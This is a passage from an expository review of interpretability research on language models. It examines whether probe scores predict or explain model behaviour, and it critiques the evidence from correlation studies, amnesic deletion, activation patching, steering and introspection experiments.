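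To test whether the tuned models rely less on syntax, the researchers would have to intervene on the models, for example by deleting syntactic information from the hidden states of both the starting model and the tuned one. Elazar and colleagues did this with parts of speech in BERT, and as in their study, random deletions would serve as a comparison. Annotators would then rate both models' answers to the same questions about calls. The claim would gain support if removing syntax harmed the tuned model's answers less than the starting model's, after allowing for the starting model's answers having less room to get worse.

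## Whether probe scores predict or explain behaviour

If models with higher probe scores also behave better, the score is an easy way to predict behaviour, even if nobody knows why it works. Using the score to explain behaviour requires evidence that the model uses the information the probe recovers. If larger, better-trained models do well on every test, for example, a probe score could predict their behaviour without explaining it.

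### Word content, length and downstream tasks

Conneau and colleagues correlated scores on their ten probing tasks with scores on SentEval's downstream tasks across more than 40 kinds of sentence vector. Word Content correlated positively with every downstream task, and SOMO and CoordInv had the next most positive correlations. SentLen correlated negatively with most downstream tasks, and TopConst and the two number tasks correlated negatively with several datasets on sentiment and sentence similarity.

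The first result probably occurs because a classifier can do well on many downstream tasks using only the words in the sentence. Some of the negative correlations may come from the datasets. One similarity dataset deliberately pairs active sentences with passive ones that mean the same, which puts vectors that emphasise structure at a disadvantage.

Encoders trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did best on downstream tasks but not on grammar. With the BiLSTM-max design, they scored 70.5% on the grammar probe TopConst, compared with 82.2% for encoders trained on English–German translation. On Word Content, they scored 87.3%, compared with 56.0% for the translation encoders.

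These correlations are weaker evidence about behaviour than they seem. SentEval's downstream tasks also train a classifier on frozen sentence vectors, so they are more like probing than like having a model write an answer. Many of the vectors also came from the same three encoder designs, so the 40 cases are not independent.

The study's training curves come closer to testing behaviour. As the translation encoders trained, most probe scores levelled off early, while translation quality kept improving. The contact-centre models' output also improved without a matching rise in probe scores.

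### Forecasting fine-tuning results

In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu and colleagues tested whether probe scores can predict how well a model will do after fine-tuning. Accurate predictions would save compute, since fine-tuning on their six tasks took about 30 GPU hours, while probing took 0.7 GPU hours and 1.3 CPU hours.

They ran seven SentEval tasks on all 12 layers of each model, which gave 84 scores per model. For each fine-tuning task, they then looked for the three scores that best predicted the result $A$ in a linear regression:

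$$\hat{A} = \theta_0 + \theta_1 s_1 + \theta_2 s_2 + \theta_3 s_3$$

Compared with a regression on random numbers, the best three scores reduced the prediction error by 42% to 81%, depending on the task.

Random numbers are a weak baseline, especially when there are many of them. Another test used all 12 layer scores from one probing task, which reduced the error by about 40% on average compared with random numbers. But the study had only 25 models and held out five at a time, so each regression fitted 12 predictors to 20 models. Under standard regression theory, 12 random predictors would give an error about 1.7 times that of predicting the average result for every model. Reducing that error by 40% makes it about the same as the error from predicting the average.

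This problem is much smaller with three scores, but there are 95,284 ways to choose three scores from 84, and with only 25 models some of them will fit well by luck. By a rough calculation, the best three of 84 columns of random noise could reduce the error by about a third. That would account for much of the 42% reduction on the hardest task to predict, but not for the 81% reduction. The selection was also unstable, as only two of the 18 selected scores stayed the same when the researchers repeated the search with smaller probing datasets.

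The choice of models limits the result further. Twenty of the 25 were copies deliberately damaged by training on scrambled text. This damage can lower both probe scores and fine-tuning results, so the regression may mostly detect how damaged a model is. That could be useful for spotting a failed training run, but it doesn't show that probes can rank undamaged models. A better test would predict fine-tuning results for undamaged models from model families that were not used to fit the regression.

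### Thirty-two models and a test of grammar

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, compared probe scores with behaviour in 32 pretrained models of up to 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs, one acceptable and one not, such as "The keys are lost" and "The keys is lost". A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. They also trained three kinds of probe to recover the links between words in a sentence's dependency tree.

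A better model might do well on both tests for reasons unrelated to syntax. To check for this, a control probe was trained to predict how similar two words are in a set of fixed word vectors, using only pairs with the same part of speech. Its score should reflect the general quality of the hidden states.

None of the three syntax probes significantly predicted overall BLiMP accuracy. For the standard structural probe, a score 10 points higher was associated with BLiMP accuracy only 1.3 points higher (p = 0.117). For subject–verb agreement, which ought to depend on syntax, the relationship was slightly negative and not significant.

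Of the 13 areas of grammar in BLiMP, only anaphor agreement, which covers words such as "herself", had a significant relationship with a syntax probe. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this is a coincidence. The control probe, which has nothing to do with syntax, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, so isolated correlations like this are easy to find.

The conclusion that probing does not predict BLiMP performance "at all" is too strong. The overall result for the structural probe implies a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.6, and 32 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

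Comparisons within a single model are more convincing because the model's general quality stays the same. For four difficult sets of sentence pairs, the researchers checked whether the probe recovered the one link that seems to matter, such as the link between subject and verb. In three of the sets, the probe and the model disagreed (one was right and the other wrong) on 40% to 60% of pairs for most models. For comparison, two unrelated tests that are each right half the time would disagree on 50%.

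They also compared each model's whole-tree probe scores on the pairs it passed with its scores on the pairs it failed. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets had at least five models with significantly higher probe scores on the pairs they passed.

None of this tests whether a change in probe score after tuning predicts a change in behaviour. A test would require measuring both changes in many tuned copies of one base model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, a study would need about 30 copies, far more than any base-and-tuned comparison described so far has used.

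### Information that a model has no reason to use

A model can encode a property that is useless for its task. Ravichander and colleagues showed this with encoders trained only on past-tense sentences, although pretrained word vectors supplied much of the tense information. When the encoders started from random word vectors instead, probes recovered tense with only 61% to 63% accuracy, compared with 61% to 64% for encoders trained on ordinary data, where tense varied.

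They then built an artificial task without natural language. The encoder received two strings of letters and had to judge whether both began with the same letter, "a" or "b". The researchers inserted a "c" later in half of the strings at random. A probe detected the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Encoders with smaller hidden states retained less of this irrelevant information and did the task equally well. Current language models have far larger hidden states, so they probably retain a lot of information that they don't need for any particular answer.

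*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) looks for "functional encodings", which are encodings a model uses when it solves a task. Grammatical number suits this aim because it has a predictable effect on behaviour. If a model uses the subject's number to choose between "is" and "are", changing the encoded number should change the verb and leave most other words unchanged.

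### Deleting a property

In amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues removed from BERT's hidden states the directions that linear probes relied on, and compared the damage with that from removing random directions. Each deletion removes the part of a hidden state $h$ that lies along the probe's direction. If $u$ is a unit vector in that direction, the new hidden state is $h' = h - (u^\top h)u$. For example, if $h = (1.5, 4.2)$ and $u = (1, 0)$, then $h' = (0, 4.2)$. For a property with many labels, each round removes one direction per label.

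The table gives results for four properties. BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. This figure is so high because the input included the word to be predicted.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends of phrases | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
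| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of dependency link | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

The results for named entities and parts of speech are good evidence that the model uses this information, since random deletion did much less damage. The result for dependency links is weak evidence, despite the largest drop, because deletion left only 30 of the 768 dimensions and random deletion was almost as harmful. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's pretraining, both kinds of deletion reduced accuracy to 4.7%.

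Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy had almost no correlation with a property's importance. They compared only six properties, so they could have missed even a strong correlation. The number of deleted directions varied from 22 to 738, which makes the drops in performance hard to compare.

The main objection to this method is that deleting one property can damage others. For example, a word's position in the sentence is related to its grammatical role, so a probe for grammatical roles may partly rely on position. Deleting the probe's directions would then remove information about position too.

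To test whether the deletion had removed only the property, the researchers gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained its output step. Accuracy should recover if nothing else was removed. For parts of speech, it rose to 97.3%, above the original 94%, because retraining with the labels adds three or four points by itself. For dependency links, it recovered only to 73.8%, so that deletion must have removed other useful information.

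When the target word was hidden, deleting part-of-speech information reduced BERT's accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". We would expect a model that had lost part-of-speech information to confuse function words with verbs, and general damage would be less likely to cause this.

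Deletion can also make a property look less important than it is, because it removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers can rebuild the property from what is left. After the researchers deleted part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The model may therefore have recovered and used a property even if deleting it from an early layer has no effect on behaviour.

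### Patching and steering

Activation patching replaces hidden states instead of deleting information from them:

1. Run the model on one text, the donor, and save its hidden state at a chosen layer and token.
2. Run the model on a second text, the target, and replace the corresponding hidden state with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and check whether the answer changes in the way the donor predicts.
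4. Repeat with donors that should not have this effect.

Patching uses the model's own hidden states, which makes it less likely to push the model into an unnatural state. But it replaces everything at that token, including information unrelated to the property, so the two texts should differ as little as possible apart from the property. Steering only adds a chosen direction, such as the one a probe found. If the model's answer doesn't change, the direction may be irrelevant, or the added vector may be too weak or in the wrong layer.

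A successful intervention in one model doesn't establish a general rule. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the interventions in a study of syntax by Tucker and colleagues (2021) changed models' behaviour in predictable ways, but the effects were not consistent across models or probes.

### Who is leaving, John or Mary?

Lu and colleagues tested probes, answers and interventions on the same sentences, using both base and instruction-tuned models. The person leaving is Mary in "John told Mary to leave" but John in "John promised Mary to leave", so a model that always chooses the nearest name gets only the first sentence right.

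The test has only 48 sentences, divided equally between English, Chinese and German and between the two types. The researchers measured three things, each a choice between the same two names:

- For the model's answers, they checked whether it gave the correct name a higher probability, and averaged the results for a direct question and a choice between paraphrases.
- For the output step, they applied the model's own output matrix to the hidden states of every layer and reported the best layer.
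- For the probe, they trained a linear classifier on 47 sentences and tested it on the remaining one, repeated this for every sentence, and reported the best layer and combination of tokens.

The table gives accuracy before and after instruction tuning, with chance at 0.5. The paper doesn't report the output step for two of the pairs.

| Model | Answers | Output step | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.594 → 0.510 | 0.708 → 0.667 | 0.938 → 0.833 |
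| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.708 → 0.771 | – | 0.986 → 0.958 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.573 → 0.510 | 0.688 → 0.583 | 0.812 → 0.625 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.708 → 0.708 | – | 0.958 → 0.750 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.562 → 0.469 | 0.604 → 0.583 | 0.604 → 0.667 |

After tuning, Qwen3-0.6B's answers lost 14.1% of their accuracy and the probe lost 11.2%. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that tuning harms the model's use of information more than its encoding of it. In absolute terms, the probe lost more accuracy (0.105 against 0.084), but the answers lost nearly all of their advantage over chance, while the probe lost about a quarter. Which loss is larger therefore depends on the measure, and the losses amount to only 8 of 96 answers and 5 of 48 probe predictions.

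The other pairs don't follow one pattern either. In Qwen3-1.7B, the answers improved while the probe score fell slightly. In Llama-3.2-3B, the probe score fell 21 points but the answers didn't change. In Gemma, the probe score rose while the answers got worse. So the change in probe score doesn't predict even the direction of the change in behaviour. Most of these changes could be noise, though, because the 95% intervals on individual scores are 0.23 to 0.42 wide.

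The scoring partly explains why the probe did best overall and the answers did worst. The answer score is an average, while the other two are the best of many attempts on the same 48 sentences. With so few sentences, the best of several dozen layers can easily reach 0.6 by luck.

### Why the largest gap is doubtful

The gap between the probe's score and the model's own answers was largest on the "promised" sentences, where the probe scored 90.3% but the tuned Qwen3-0.6B answered only 25.0% correctly when asked directly. This looks like clear evidence that the model encodes the answer but doesn't use it.

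However, the probe may only have recognised the verbs. The correct label was the same for every "promised" sentence, and all eight German ones used the same verb. The probe's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 47.2% on verbs missing from its training data. All six smaller models had a similar problem. Only Qwen3-14B passed, with 98.6% accuracy on the original test and 97.2% on new verbs.

Qwen3-14B scored only 58.3% when choosing between paraphrases of the "promised" sentences, but 94% to 96% when the researchers presented the options in both orders and averaged the results. Much of its apparent failure therefore came from the way they asked. Neither model clearly provides the missing evidence, since the large one could usually give the right answer and it is doubtful that the probe recovered the relation in the small one.

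The researchers steered the tuned Qwen3-0.6B by adding the probe's direction to its hidden states at strengths from −5 to 5. No answer in the sets they examined switched to the other name. They conclude that the output does not depend on this direction. That would make sense if the direction mainly distinguishes verbs.

Lu and colleagues patched in hidden states from sentences the model had answered correctly and compared the effect with that of states from sentences it had answered incorrectly. In two base models, the states from correctly answered sentences helped most at or near the probe's best layer. In two tuned models, they helped most at layers 26 and 27, while the probe did best at layers 16 and 17. This gap is the basis for the ten-layer delay that Lu and colleagues attribute to instruction tuning.

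The ten-layer figure is weakly supported. The researchers tested only Qwen3-0.6B both before and after tuning, and its best patching layer moved six to eight layers, from 18–20 to 26. The patching result is also for "promised" sentences, for which the tuned model's best probe was at layer 19 instead of 16, which reduces the gap to seven layers. The researchers patched only from the probe's best layer onwards, so they could not have found an earlier peak.

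### Probing and prompting on analogies

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compared probing with prompting on two kinds of analogy. One task was to find stories that illustrate the same proverb, and the other was to find phrases with parallel structure in Augustine's Latin sermons. The score, mean average precision, is 1 if every true match ranks above every other candidate.

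On the sermons, a probe on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93, while the same model scored 0.18 when prompted. On the stories, both methods scored about 0.35. McGovern and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the parallels in the sermons but can't use them when prompted.

A simpler explanation is that parallel phrases usually occur close together. Ranking the candidates only by their distance from the original phrase scored 0.98, better than the probe, and adding the hidden states did not improve the score. The probe could benefit from distance because the hidden states of nearby phrases reflect their shared context. The prompt listed the candidates in random order to remove this cue. The two methods therefore had different information, so the gap between their scores doesn't show that the model failed to use something it had encoded.

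The parallels can be found without that cue. With the same kind of prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 0.90 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.91. The researchers could make the comparison fair for Llama by choosing wrong candidates that are as close to the original phrase as the right ones.

Instruction tuning made almost no difference to the probes, which scored 0.928 and 0.926 on the sermons and 0.351 and 0.349 on the stories. When McGovern and colleagues prompted the Llama models to compare a true match with a wrong candidate, the models ranked them correctly only 45% to 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. They treat the agreement between the two methods on the stories as support for probing, but if 0.35 is roughly the score for random ranking, probing and prompting may both have failed.

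### Probe scores near the ceiling while answers improve

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found a much clearer separation between probe scores and answers. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its hidden states at one of them, and asked the model which sentence had been altered. On the same trials, a linear probe predicted the altered sentence from the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

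| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe score was already close to its maximum when the model did no better than guessing (11.1%), so it could hardly have predicted the later improvement. The study covers pretraining rather than instruction tuning, but it shows that training can greatly improve a model's answers while the relevant probe score barely changes.

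The added vector was four times as long as a typical hidden state, so the probe had an easy task. Even when the model had random weights, before any training, the probe scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels. The probe also had 288 labelled training trials per run, while the model's prompt contained no examples. Some of the early gap between the probe and the model may therefore come from the model not yet being able to interpret the question.

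The model's answers also depended on which layer the researchers added the vector to. In the released base model, accuracy was 89.6% when they altered the first layer (layer 0) and only 37.7% at layer 6. A researcher who tested only layer 6 might wrongly conclude that the model could not report most alterations. Rubin and colleagues chose the main setting after seeing results for several settings, partly because it gave the best answers. They also note that their experiment doesn't establish whether the model uses the same features as the probe.

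### Which evidence supports which claim

In a comparison between a base model and a tuned one, the evidence has to match the claim.

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A probe beats text-only and control baselines | The hidden states encode the property in a form this probe can recover |
| Probe scores correlate with behaviour across many models | The score can help forecast behaviour in similar models |
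| Changes in both correlate across many tuned copies of one base model | A change in score can help forecast the effect of that kind of tuning |
| A probe succeeds where the model's answers fail, on the same items and with the same cues available | The hidden states contain information that could improve the answers |
| Deleting the property does more harm than random deletion, and restoring the labels repairs it | The model uses the property, or something closely tied to it, at or after that layer |
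| Patching from a matched donor changes the answer as predicted | The replaced hidden states affect the answer; if the texts differ only in the property, the property is the likely cause |
| Steering along the probe's direction changes the answer as predicted, and random directions do not | That direction can affect the answer |
| The same deletion harms the tuned model less than the base model, after allowing for their different starting scores | The tuned model relies less on the property for that task |
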